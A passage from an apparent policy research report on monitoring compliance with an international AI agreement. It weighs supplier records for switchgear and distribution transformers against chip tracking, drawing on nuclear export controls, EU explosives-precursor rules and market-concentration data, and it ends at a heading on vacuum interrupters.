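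The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. The list includes frequency converters that can operate at 600 hertz or more and hold the frequency steady. Member governments write the list into their own export rules, and the UK government's control list (2025) marks the items that come from it. A company must apply for a license to export a listed converter, so its government learns the buyer and the stated use before the goods leave. Intelligence agencies also watch the trade, and Baker describes their use of human sources, intercepted shipments and information from other agencies.

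Sales of this equipment have exposed a secret program at least once. In 1978 a member of the British Parliament asked publicly about a British factory's sale of inverters, a type of frequency converter, to Pakistan, which was secretly building centrifuges. Britain then tightened its export controls, but Pakistan still got its centrifuges. Iran later had a domestic supplier. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to sabotage Iranian centrifuges, searched for converters from two manufacturers, one in Finland and one in Tehran.

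It is hard to say how many illicit orders the rule has caught or how many sellers it covers. It applies to every exporter in a member country whose product meets the specification, and the number of possible sellers is growing. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, finds that covert nuclear and missile programs still rely heavily on outside supply, but that more countries now make and supply such goods.

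The wider history of nuclear procurement suggests that purchase records are more useful for testing a cover story than for finding a site. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy agency bought large quantities of barite, a heavy mineral useful for radiation shielding. Syria later told inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals. According to Baker, the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria had stopped the deliveries after Israel bombed a building that the IAEA believed was very likely a reactor. The contradiction damaged Syria's account, but the IAEA began to investigate the building only after the bombing.

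Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be secret nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it learned of the facilities mainly or entirely from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers after the Gulf War. This suggests that a monitor without the support of an intelligence service should expect to find less. It doesn't show that procurement monitoring failed, because the intelligence agencies may have got some of their leads by watching purchases.

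The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran avoided the problem of many sellers by requiring Iran, the buyer, to notify an oversight body of a wide range of nuclear-related purchases, whoever the seller was. An AI agreement could require the same of buyers of data center equipment. The monitor could then compare their declarations with whatever supplier records it had to look for undeclared purchases.

No technical threshold like the 600-hertz one separates a data center's switchgear or distribution transformers from a hospital's. Most factory motors don't need 600 hertz, so that rule exempts most sales, and each remaining buyer has an unusual need to explain. Export licensing also covers only goods that cross a border, which suits a rule aimed at countries that can't make what they need. The United States and China, the two countries an AI agreement would most need to cover, both make switchgear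 and distribution transformers at home, so export licensing would miss their domestic sales.

### Chemicals that can become explosives

The European Union has applied supplier reporting to a much larger group of sellers, those who sell explosives precursors, which are chemicals that people can turn into homemade bombs. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) notes that printer ink, disinfectants, shampoo, carpet cleaner and nail polish remover contain low concentrations of them, while industry uses high concentrations to treat metal and make drugs. Nobody could track every sale, so the law relies on sellers to notice unusual ones.

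The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) aims to limit the public's access to the most dangerous precursors and to ensure that businesses throughout the supply chain report suspicious transactions. According to EUbusiness, a seller of a restricted substance must verify the customer's identity and need for it. Other listed chemicals can be sold without these limits, but sellers must still report suspicious purchases. Suspicion depends mainly on the customer's behavior, such as asking for an unusual quantity, insisting on paying a large sum in cash or failing to explain the intended use. Reports go to a national contact point, usually a police or security office, which must also take reports of thefts and disappearances. Online marketplaces have the same duty to report, according to a European Parliament summary.

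The law does not limit how many sellers it covers. Its reporting duty applies to businesses from chemical wholesalers to retailers, which must far outnumber the makers of medium-voltage equipment. Such a broad duty is therefore legally possible, but getting sellers to carry it out is harder. The duty began under an earlier regulation that took effect in September 2014, and in 2018 the European Commission named insufficient awareness along the supply chain as one reason misuse continued. It also found that national authorities did not enforce the rules well enough.

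The results up to that point were mixed. Member states received more reports of suspicious transactions, and the quantity of precursors on sale to the public fell. But the European Commission concluded that the restrictions did not stop people from obtaining precursors and making bombs with them. Its *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with homemade explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London's Parsons Green and Lyon, all after the first reporting duty took effect. The Commission keeps the details of incidents confidential to protect investigations, so there may be successes that outsiders can't see. The 2019 regulation was meant to close some of the gaps, and the Commission was still evaluating it in November 2025.

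A rule based on suspicion would probably work worse for switchgear. A private customer who wants a large amount of concentrated hydrogen peroxide stands out, because few people need it at home. Nearly all buyers of medium-voltage switchgear are companies with engineers, drawings and a bank account, and a secret AI developer would have all of these too. The EU rule also targets individuals and small groups acting against their own governments. If a government were behind the secret data center, it could tell the manufacturers in its territory not to report.

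Switchgear is easier to monitor in another respect. A line-up of medium-voltage switchgear is a large industrial purchase, and Wood Mackenzie modeled US hyperscale demand in 2025 at only 786 units. Unlike shops that sell nail polish remover, switchgear manufacturers have few enough orders that a law could require them to report every sale above a certain size, so salespeople would not have to judge which customers look suspicious.

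## The case for tracking AI chips instead

Even a complete record of switchgear and transformer sales would not show which buyers run AI chips. Some researchers therefore think a monitor should put little effort into buildings or their electrical equipment and instead track the chips from the factories that make them. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart make this case most directly, in a short appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They are writing about a treaty between governments, one of which may be using all the resources of a state to cheat.

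### Twenty small clusters in place of one

Their argument starts with distributed training, in which several data centers train one model together. In a common version, each site trains a copy of the model on its own share of the data and regularly exchanges updates with the others. Google trained Gemini Ultra this way across several data centers, over its own fast network. Newer methods exchange updates less often, so they can work over slower connections.

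Scher and Thiergart imagine a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split evenly among 20 data centers. They think a government intent on breaking an agreement could easily afford the split, even if it raised the cost by 30 percent. Each cluster of 5,000 H100s would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 MW, so a state could put the chips in an existing one. Some H100 servers use air cooling, which makes the building less distinctive. A state could also generate the power itself, since the US Navy alone has at least 100 reactors that each produce tens of megawatts or more.

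Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, a single site with all 100,000 chips needs 63 distribution transformers. Splitting the chips among twenty 6 MW clusters, each with four transformers, takes about 80, so it doesn't reduce the total amount of medium-voltage equipment. But it replaces one conspicuous order with 20 that an ordinary factory could place, for sites that may not need a large transformer.

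The sites will also shrink. If chip performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 each year, a cluster equivalent to 5,000 H100s will need about 1.5 MW in three years, which one distribution transformer can supply. Better algorithms also cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year, according to an estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. If both trends held for two years, a training run that now needs 130 MW would need about 6 MW.

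How much this matters depends on the purpose of the monitoring. Scher and Thiergart note that developers with the most computing capacity benefit from the same improvements, so they may continue to have the most capable systems. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Monitors who only want to follow the leading developers can concentrate on sites like it, but the small clusters matter for an agreement that forbids training above a fixed limit.

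Distributed training also gives a monitor more sites to find, a drawback that the appendix doesn't discuss. Twenty sites have twenty sets of builders, operators and suppliers. If a monitor has a 5 percent chance of finding each site, independently of the others, it has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one. A single state running every site could probably make the chances less independent, but dividing a cluster would still have this drawback. Scher and Thiergart also say they base their expectation that distributed training will work well enough on a cursory understanding of the research.

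### A narrower supply chain

Chips are closer than buildings to what an AI agreement would regulate. Scher and Thiergart consider a rule that would make governments declare every data center above 5 MW. It would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks, and any inspectors who got inside would look for AI chips anyway. They cite a 2024 estimate by Goldman Sachs that more than 80 percent of data center power went to computing other than AI. That share has very probably fallen since, but transformer records cover even more that is unrelated to AI, because they also include hospitals and factories.

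The chips also come from few places. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 fabrication plants that a monitor would need to watch. Koopmanschap and Barten point to further bottlenecks after fabrication. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and TSMC dominates the packaging that joins the two.

Tracking would begin with governments declaring the chips that already exist and inspectors counting them. The monitor would then follow each new chip from the fabrication plant through testing and packaging to a registered data center, where cameras or inspectors would check that it stayed. Future chips could help by sending signed replies to servers at known places to prove their location. Since no signal travels faster than light, each reply's delay would limit how far away the chip could be. This works only while the chip's signing key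 stays secret, because anyone who extracted the key could have another device answer from somewhere else.

### Where the search for hidden sites fails

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the work into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing all new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as clusters shrink. A monitor can watch a chip at a known site however small the cluster is, and can shut the site down as a last resort. If the monitor loses track of new chips, governments can halt production, but they have no such fallback for a site that nobody has found.

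They describe how the outward signs of a data center become harder to detect as its size decreases. The last column of the table below has been added to show the number of distribution transformers, using the worked example's assumptions.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible outside | Distribution transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 6 or 7 |
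| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as at hospitals and hotels | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A small part of one |

A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs an unusual amount of cooling for the size of its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. For a cluster of 1,000, neither the building nor its cooling stands out. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

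The evidence for a limit near 10 MW is thin. It comes from one program for recognizing data centers in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although 100,000 would be difficult.

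Some agreements would apply to much smaller clusters. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of clusters with 16 or more H100s. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kW, less than 1 percent of what a distribution transformer can supply, so no record of electrical equipment could reveal a cluster of that size.

The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review mostly favor tracking chips. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and six include tracking of chip production. Their table lists eight ways to find hidden capacity, none of which covers purchases of electrical equipment. Elsewhere they list "sales records" as a possible source of information, but they don't specify what was sold. The omission from the table doesn't mean that anyone tested equipment purchases and rejected them. The table leaves out suppliers' documents even though one of the eight proposals,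 by Baker and colleagues, mentions them.

### Known owners, unknown locations

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI figures in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips have been traced to an owner but only 15 percent have been located. These two shares are less comparable than they look, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that chips are much easier to follow than data centers.

The totals are in H100-equivalents, and one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The 15 percent comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in 2025, when the database covered only 13 American sites, with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered. *Largest AI Data Center*, an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, allows a fairer comparison. At the end of March, the database covered 26 percent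 of the H100-equivalents (5.2 million of 20.2 million), while 78 percent of the total had a named owner.

Coverage roughly tripled over the next 13 months, while the world's total AI computing capacity also grew. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the database puts coverage at 46 percent of that capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Chips seemed hard to locate in 2025 in large part because people had examined so few sites. Data centers below 100 MW are still a large gap, though, and most of the sites that Epoch AI added belong to companies that weren't trying to hide them.

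"Traced to an owner" also overstates what Epoch AI did, which was to estimate ownership without following individual chips. According to its *Methodology* for the ownership figures, Epoch AI divided up total sales using Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. This works because ownership is so concentrated. Epoch AI attributes 71 percent of the capacity to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. For xAI, it instead estimated the company's chips from the capacity of its data centers, so some of the ownership data already depends on evidence about facilities.

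Of the remaining 4.5 million H100-equivalents, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose, since a cluster of that size would nearly match Colossus 2.

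### Chips that tracking would miss

Chips become much harder to follow once they leave the factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of US export controls. The 90 percent confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

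The largest alleged cases involve companies with an ordinary reason to handle chips. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips through an intermediary. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's check found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. Trade statistics show a similar gap. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Few plants make the chips, but the chips then pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, and they can go missing at any of these.

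These cases are weaker evidence against tracking than they may seem, because the chips were sold without the kind of registry that Scher and Thiergart propose. A working registry might have revealed the Megaspeed discrepancy much sooner. But it would not recover chips that had already disappeared, and most existing chips have no built-in way to verify their location.

Tracking also misses chips made by companies outside the scheme. A scheme run by the United States and its allies could cover TSMC and Nvidia but would have no records from Huawei, which makes AI chips in China. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, but that is still enough for large clusters. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and a capacity of 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. A treaty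 that included China could mostly close this gap by putting inspectors in Huawei's chip plants.

Until then, outsiders have to find such clusters from evidence about the site. Epoch AI distinguishes AI data centers from warehouses and factories by their combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation. The generators and substation are electrical equipment, but analysts can see them in satellite images without suppliers' help. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data center construction as well as chips, and think that monitoring data centers may be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less able to hide them than states are.

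### What electrical equipment could still add

If a registry recorded every new chip from the first day of an agreement, a hidden cluster could contain only older chips. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the monitor would then need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement began. For that search, suppliers' records from the preceding years would be more useful than reports of new orders. It could therefore be worth requiring manufacturers to keep delivery records well before any agreement exists, even without requiring them to report anything yet.

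A monitor could also use a registry to estimate how much equipment to look for. The gap in Megaspeed's inventory is about 50,000 chips. Even at the H100's power draw, their servers would need about 62 MW, and so about 32 distribution transformers. Most of the chips are probably newer than the H100 and draw more power. A monitor who knew how many chips were missing, and had some idea of when and where they vanished, could check purchases on roughly that scale instead of investigating every unusual order.

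Whoever had the chips could still divide them among ten buildings with four transformers each. They could also install them in data centers with spare electrical capacity, and then suppliers would have no new purchase to report.

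## How many companies make the equipment

Collecting delivery records from manufacturers is practical only if there aren't too many manufacturers. MarketsandMarkets' *Schneider Electric and ABB are Leading Players in the Switchgear Market* describes the world switchgear market as fragmented, with the five largest makers holding about 20 to 35 percent. But Stratview Research's *Data Center Switchgear Market* (2025) describes the data center switchgear market as highly consolidated, with five or six firms holding more than 80 percent. A monitor might give up on switchgear based on the first estimate, or think that half a dozen agreements would be enough based on the second.

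### Why the estimates differ

MarketsandMarkets values the market for switchgear of every voltage, sold to all buyers, at $104 billion in 2025. Stratview counts only the switchgear that data centers buy, worth $4.8 billion in 2024, or less than 5 percent of that total. If the same five firms lead both markets and make 80 percent of the sales to data centers, those sales are less than 4 percent of all switchgear sales. The five firms would then need 17 to 33 percent of the remaining market for their combined share to fall within MarketsandMarkets' range, so both estimates of their share could be right.

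There are also reasons to expect data centers to buy from fewer firms. MarketsandMarkets says that Chinese and Indian makers do well at home because of low prices and long relationships with local utilities, which adds many small firms to the world market. But a data center operator in a hurry is more likely to want one supplier that can deliver and service a full range of equipment.

A third estimate falls between the other two. MarketsandMarkets' *Top Data Center Power Companies* gives Schneider Electric, ABB, Eaton, Vertiv and Delta Electronics a combined 41 to 43 percent of the market for data center power equipment, which also includes UPS systems, generators and batteries. Delta, a Taiwanese company, isn't one of the top five switchgear makers.

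None of these figures is very reliable. Stratview expects data centers to buy $13.6 billion of switchgear in 2031, while MarketPublishers' *Global Data Center Switchgear Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* (2026) expects only $4.1 billion in 2032. Their growth rates imply 2026 markets of roughly $6.5 billion and $2.7 billion, respectively. These estimates of the market's size differ by more than a factor of two, so the firms' estimates of each company's share can't be very accurate either. MarketPublishers also lists "Hitachi Energy (ABB)" as a single company, although ABB sold its power grids business to Hitachi and kept its medium-voltage switchgear business.

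Better public data would be hard to find. In 2010, the European Commission found that makers of medium-voltage equipment don't publish price lists and that the value of a winning bid usually stays private. Company accounts don't help much, because the largest makers combine switchgear with many other products. Schneider includes its switchgear in Energy Management, one of its two businesses, and ABB includes its switchgear in its Electrification segment, which covers everything from substations to end users. Stratview's 80 percent figure also combines voltages, and most of the switchgear it counts is low-voltage.

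### What the concentration measures mean for a monitor

Economists have two common ways to summarize market shares. The five-firm share is the sum of the five largest. The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of every firm's share, in percentage points:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + ... + *s*ₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with thousands of tiny firms scores close to zero. Squaring gives large firms more weight. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

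Two hypothetical markets roughly match the two switchgear estimates. In the first, five firms have 7 percent of the market each and 65 have 1 percent each, so the index is 5 × 49 + 65 × 1 = 310. In the second, five firms have 16 percent each and 20 have 1 percent each, so the index is 5 × 256 + 20 × 1 = 1,300.

| | Fragmented market | Concentrated market |
|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 70 | 25 |
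| Five-firm share | 35% | 80% |
| Herfindahl index | 310 | 1,300 |
| Equivalent number of equal firms | 32 | 8 |
| Firms that must report to cover 80% of sales | 50 | 5 |
| Firms that must report to cover 95% of sales | 65 | 20 |

US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800, so even the second market doesn't qualify. But the agencies use the index to judge whether large firms can raise prices. A monitor also needs to track the small firms, because a developer who wants to avoid notice will buy from one of them, and they hardly affect the index. Suppose the 20 small firms in the second market were instead 200 firms with 0.1 percent each. The index would fall only from 1,300 to 1,282, but the monitor would need reports from 155 firms instead of 20 to cover 95 percent of sales.

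Stratview's 80 percent figure also describes only where data centers have bought their switchgear so far. Factories and hospitals use much the same cabinets, so a developer who wanted to hide could order from a company that had never sold to a data center, and Stratview's market wouldn't include that company. Even if the figure is right, it helps only with estimating what ordinary data centers buy.

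### The US count of transformer makers

Regulators have produced better evidence than market research firms, at least for distribution transformers. The US Department of Energy sets efficiency standards for them, and its April rule (Federal Register, 2024) identifies 36 companies that sell them in the United States. At least two of these only relabel other companies' products, which leaves at most 34 original manufacturers. Manufacturers, which by law include importers, must certify to the department that their products comply. The department combined its certification database with a similar one in California, trade association directories and interviews, so it is unlikely to have missed many sizeable sellers.

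The rule covers three kinds of transformer: liquid-immersed, medium-voltage dry-type, and low-voltage dry-type. Liquid-immersed transformers, which include most padmount units, have their coils in oil that cools and insulates them. Dry-type transformers rely on air and often go indoors. The low-voltage dry-type ones do a different job from the transformers that bring power into a data center hall.

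| Type | Share of shipments | Makers that supply over 80% | Estimated share made in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-immersed | Over 80% | 7 | 85% |
| Low-voltage dry-type | About 16% | 11 | 15% |
| Medium-voltage dry-type | Under 1% | 8 | 75% |

If seven makers of liquid-immersed transformers hold 80 percent of the market, the Herfindahl index is at least 80²/7, or about 914, and it is higher if their shares are unequal. That market would be far more concentrated than the world market for distribution transformers, where MarketsandMarkets put the five leaders' combined share at only 20 to 30 percent. Howard, one of the American makers, told the department in comments on the rule that hiring 1,000 to 2,000 people would increase its workforce by 25 to 50 percent, so it must have about 4,000 employees. In the department's model, about 9,300 people make liquid-immersed transformers in the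 whole country. Howard's share of the industry could therefore be substantial, depending on how many of its employees make other products.

This count weakens the coverage argument for watching only the grid connection, at least in the United States. To catch an evasive buyer of 68 transformers, a monitor would need reports covering between 57 and 99.9 percent of sales, depending on the size of the market and the makers' spare capacity. Reports from the seven leading makers would meet only the lowest of those requirements. But a government monitor could also require reports from the other 27, and 34 companies that already file paperwork with the Department of Energy are a manageable number. A research group would have a much harder time because it would have to persuade each company to cooperate.

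The number 34 is an imperfect count of medium-voltage suppliers. It includes companies that make any kind of covered transformer, and three of them are small firms that make only low-voltage units. It would also leave out a company that makes only units above 5 MVA, where the rule stops, such as the 7.5 MVA units in the largest of the Argonne designs. The seven leaders may also owe their position to small transformers for homes. Manufacturers shipped about 1.5 million distribution transformers in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* (2026), while Wood Mackenzie's figure for hyperscale data centers in 2025 is 1,573 padmounts, about a thousandth as many. Nobody seems to have published market shares for 2.5 or 3 MVA units.

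The shortage has probably attracted new sellers since the department made its count. Better data may come from the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), which asked in June for information on how the efficiency standards taking effect in 2029 affect domestic manufacturing capacity and supply chains.

### What merger cases show about switchgear

Switchgear has no comparable efficiency rule, so there is no official count of its makers. The best substitute is the market shares that competition authorities examine before they allow large companies to merge. The European Commission's *Case No COMP/M.5755* (2010) cleared Schneider Electric's purchase of the distribution business of Areva T&D, a French rival. It gives 2008 market shares for the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU countries and a few neighbors. The shares appear only as ranges, such as 20 to 30 percent, to protect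 business secrets.

The midpoint of each range gives a rough idea of concentration. In the table, primary distribution means the stage just after high voltage becomes medium voltage. Switchgear made up nearly all of the merging companies' sales at that stage.

| Market in 2008, after the merger | Schneider with Areva | ABB | Siemens | Approximate five-firm share | Approximate Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
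| EEA, primary distribution equipment | 30–40% | 20–30% | 10–20% | 85% | 2,200 |
| EEA, distribution transformers | 10–20% | 10–20% | 10–20% | 60% | 900 |
| World, primary distribution equipment | 10–20% | 10–20% | 5–10% | 48% | 600 |

The European market for medium-voltage switchgear, then, was concentrated, more so than the market for distribution transformers. The world market was much less concentrated because each region had its own makers. The merging companies estimated these shares themselves, and they had a reason to make them look small because they wanted the merger approved. But the Commission also questioned competitors and customers, who confirmed that strong rivals would remain.

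Some of the difference between regions comes from technical standards. The European Commission's *Case M.8678* (2018), on ABB's purchase of General Electric's Industrial Solutions division, explains that equipment built to US standards has often been too different to sell where international standards apply. This concerned low-voltage products, but the Commission thought differing standards might also confine medium-voltage markets to Europe. In the earlier case, most respondents said the major manufacturers could supply to any standard. Both may be true, since a multinational can keep several product lines while a small Polish or Chinese maker may have only one. If so, a hidden data center in the United States would have fewer possible suppliers than a list of the world's switchgear makers suggests.

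Mergers since 2008 have made the industry more concentrated. A merger raises the Herfindahl index by twice the product of the two firms' percentage shares. In 2012 the European Commission reviewed Eaton's purchase of Cooper. Each had at most 5 percent of the European medium-voltage market in 2008, so on those shares the merger would have raised the index by no more than 50 points. In the 2018 case, the overlap between ABB and General Electric in ordinary medium-voltage switchgear was too small for the Commission to analyze in detail, which in its practice means a combined share below 20 percent. Vertiv became a significant switchgear maker in 2021 by paying $1.8 billion for E&I Engineering, which Stratview says then ranked fifth in data center switchgear.

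New companies have also entered the market. Respondents in 2010 thought the investment and know-how required made entry difficult, but they could name recent entrants from Poland, Turkey, Lebanon, Portugal and several other countries. Buyers relied on two or three suppliers on average and usually had others approved, so they could switch easily.

The 2010 case also gives a rare indication of how much spare capacity small makers have. The merging companies were using 80 to 90 percent of their capacity to make secondary switchgear, the kind installed close to the point of use. They said this was 10 to 20 percent higher than their competitors' average. If those figures are right, perhaps a quarter of the competitors' capacity was idle. In the coverage calculation, that would put *f*, the share of output that non-reporting makers can free up, closer to 30 percent than to 10. But the companies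 had an interest in reporting that their rivals had spare capacity, because it made the merger look harmless, and the recession in Europe had probably left more capacity idle than usual. Switchgear lead times averaged 44 weeks in 2025, so there is probably much less spare capacity now. Small makers still tend to have more than large ones, and a developer trying to avoid notice would approach them first.

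### Makers by region

Every company below except Fortune Electric appears in the merger cases, the transformer rule, or the lists of leading makers by MarketsandMarkets, Stratview and MarketPublishers. The trade press covers Fortune Electric. The list is far from complete.

| Home region | Examples |
|---|---|
| Europe, selling worldwide | Schneider Electric, ABB, Siemens, Legrand |
| Europe, mostly regional | Ormazabal (Spain), Efacec (Portugal), ZPUE (Poland), Driescher (Germany) |
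| United States | Eaton (registered in Ireland), GE Vernova, Vertiv, Powell Industries, S&C Electric, IEM, ESS Metron, Howard |
| Japan | Mitsubishi Electric, Toshiba, Fuji Electric, Takaoka Toko |
| South Korea | LS Electric, HD Hyundai Electric, Hyosung Heavy Industries |
| Taiwan | Fortune Electric, Delta Electronics |
| China | Guangzhou Baiyun, Guangdong Mingyang, CHINT, Shijiazhuang Kelin, Beijing Sifang, XD Group |
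| Elsewhere | Crompton Greaves (India), WEG (Brazil), Matelec (Lebanon), Alfanar (Saudi Arabia) |

American specialists such as Powell Industries and IEM are much smaller than Schneider or Eaton, but they already know US standards and customers. If a reporting scheme covered only the multinationals, these specialists would be the obvious alternative for buyers who wanted to avoid reporting.

Asian exporters are another alternative, and the shortage has strengthened their position. *AI power race lifts transformer demand, gives Fortune Electric pricing edge* (Liu, 2026), published in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes, reports that long waits at Siemens, ABB and GE have shifted bargaining power in the industry. A December 2025 Digitimes headline put Fortune Electric's transformer orders above NT$120 billion (nearly $4 billion) and linked them to Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. Those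 orders may include large transformers as well as distribution transformers. MarketsandMarkets now lists South Korea's LS Electric and HD Hyundai Electric among ten key switchgear makers worldwide. In 2010, the European Commission's respondents were still predicting that Korean companies would enter the European market.

### How much the United States imports

Estimates of imports vary almost as much as estimates of market share. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would supply half of US distribution transformers in 2025, a figure that Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* also reports. The Congressional Research Service puts imports at 25 to 30 percent, mostly from Taiwan, Canada and Mexico.

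The lower range fits the Department of Energy's figures. Weighting the department's estimates of domestic production by each type's share of shipments gives imports of about 26 percent, but low-voltage units, which mostly come from Canada and Mexico, make up about half of those imports. The department's estimate implies that only 15 percent of liquid-immersed transformers came from abroad. The department made that estimate before April 2024, and imports may have grown quickly since then because American buyers have been short of transformers. Wood Mackenzie may also have counted by value or capacity, which would give more weight to large units. Either way, a reporting law that covered only domestic factories could miss as many as half of the distribution transformers sold.

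Switchgear imports come mainly from Mexico. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *America’s AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* uses customs data to show that they grew from $12.3 billion in 2020 to $21.7 billion in 2025.

| Source of US switchgear imports, 2025 | Share by value |
|---|---|
| Mexico | 40% |
| Canada | 9% |
| Germany | 6% |
| China | 6% (down from 14% in 2020) |

The coalition campaigns for tariffs and domestic production, so it has a reason to emphasize imports. The customs category also covers control panels of every voltage. Still, the coalition's data suggest that Mexico makes what it exports. From 2020 to 2025, Mexico shipped $41.5 billion of this equipment to the United States and bought only $0.46 billion from China.

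Some imported switchgear comes from companies that the monitor could reach without much trouble. Schneider, for example, has factories in Mexico and Canada, and it would be near the top of any list of reporting suppliers. A scheme that applied to companies wherever they manufacture would therefore cover more equipment than one that applied only to American plants.

The country of origin on a customs form can also mislead. China's share of US transformer imports fell from about 27 percent in 2020 to 10 percent in 2025. Over the same period, Chinese exports of transformers to Vietnam rose by $1.5 billion a year, and Vietnamese exports to the United States rose by $1.4 billion. The coalition thinks some Chinese transformers may be passing through Vietnam to avoid tariffs. The two increases are similar, but the category includes power converters and chargers, which Vietnam's electronics industry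 uses and makes, so they are weak evidence about transformers for data centers.

China remains an important source of bigger transformers. According to Wood Mackenzie figures that the coalition cites, US utilities imported more than 8,000 high-power transformers from China in the first ten months of 2025, up from fewer than 1,500 in all of 2022.

### Who supplies data centers in China

Customs records don't cover equipment that Chinese companies make and install in China. MarketPublishers profiles 30 makers of data center switchgear, and 13 of them are Chinese. Baiyun and Mingyang, both from Guangdong province, are among the first ten it names, alongside Schneider, Eaton and Siemens. Stratview's list of ten leading companies includes none from mainland China. If MarketPublishers is right to count Chinese companies among the main suppliers, Stratview's estimate that five or six firms hold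 80 percent of the market may apply mainly outside China.

Western companies also sell in China. Schneider and ABB both have factories there and could in principle report what those factories deliver. But the Chinese government could forbid this, and the local staff would have to obey. It is hard to find a public estimate of how Chinese data centers split their orders between Western and Chinese makers.

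Every important electrical component at Huawei's data center in Horinger could plausibly have come from a Chinese company, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Who made the site's transformers and switchgear does not seem to be public. The site runs on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and a company that has already lost access to the best Western chips has good reason not to depend on Western switchgear. Huawei is also a leading supplier of data center power equipment itself, according to MarketsandMarkets. Epoch AI estimates that the site has just 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. If the site's 170 MW is its total load, it needs about 72 distribution transformers of 2.5 MVA without spares, or 96 with one spare for every three.

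A monitor relying on Western firms would then miss the site completely, and its estimate for the whole country would be wrong too. Suppose commercial cloud companies in China buy 100 line-ups of switchgear in a year, half of them from Western firms, while Huawei and state-backed projects buy another 100, only five of them from Western firms. The monitor sees 55 line-ups. If it knows the Western share only from the commercial market, it doubles that number and estimates 110, when the true total is 200. Most of the missing line-ups went to Huawei and state-backed projects, the buyers that would be most important to monitor under an AI agreement.

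Chinese makers could easily supply everything the country's AI data centers need. Epoch AI attributes about 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese owners. If all of them were in China, they would need about 700 distribution transformers at the H100's power draw, or about 1,000 at the higher draw per H100-equivalent that the Horinger figures imply. Manufacturers shipped 1.5 million distribution transformers in the United States in 2021, so 1,000 would be less than 0.1% of a year's shipments there. China's industry is probably larger, since China accounts for about half the world's transformer market.

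## Components that the manufacturers share

Companies that assemble switchgear and transformers buy many of the parts, sometimes from one another. Powell Industries, an American switchgear specialist, has only one supplier for some components, according to a disclosure to investors reproduced in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Powell adds that a competitor may also be its supplier or customer on a given project. If only a few companies made a part that every manufacturer needed, a monitor might watch only those companies. Powell doesn't name its single-source components, but the most likely candidates for such a part are the vacuum interrupters and protective relays in switchgear and the steel in transformer cores.

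### Vacuum interrupters

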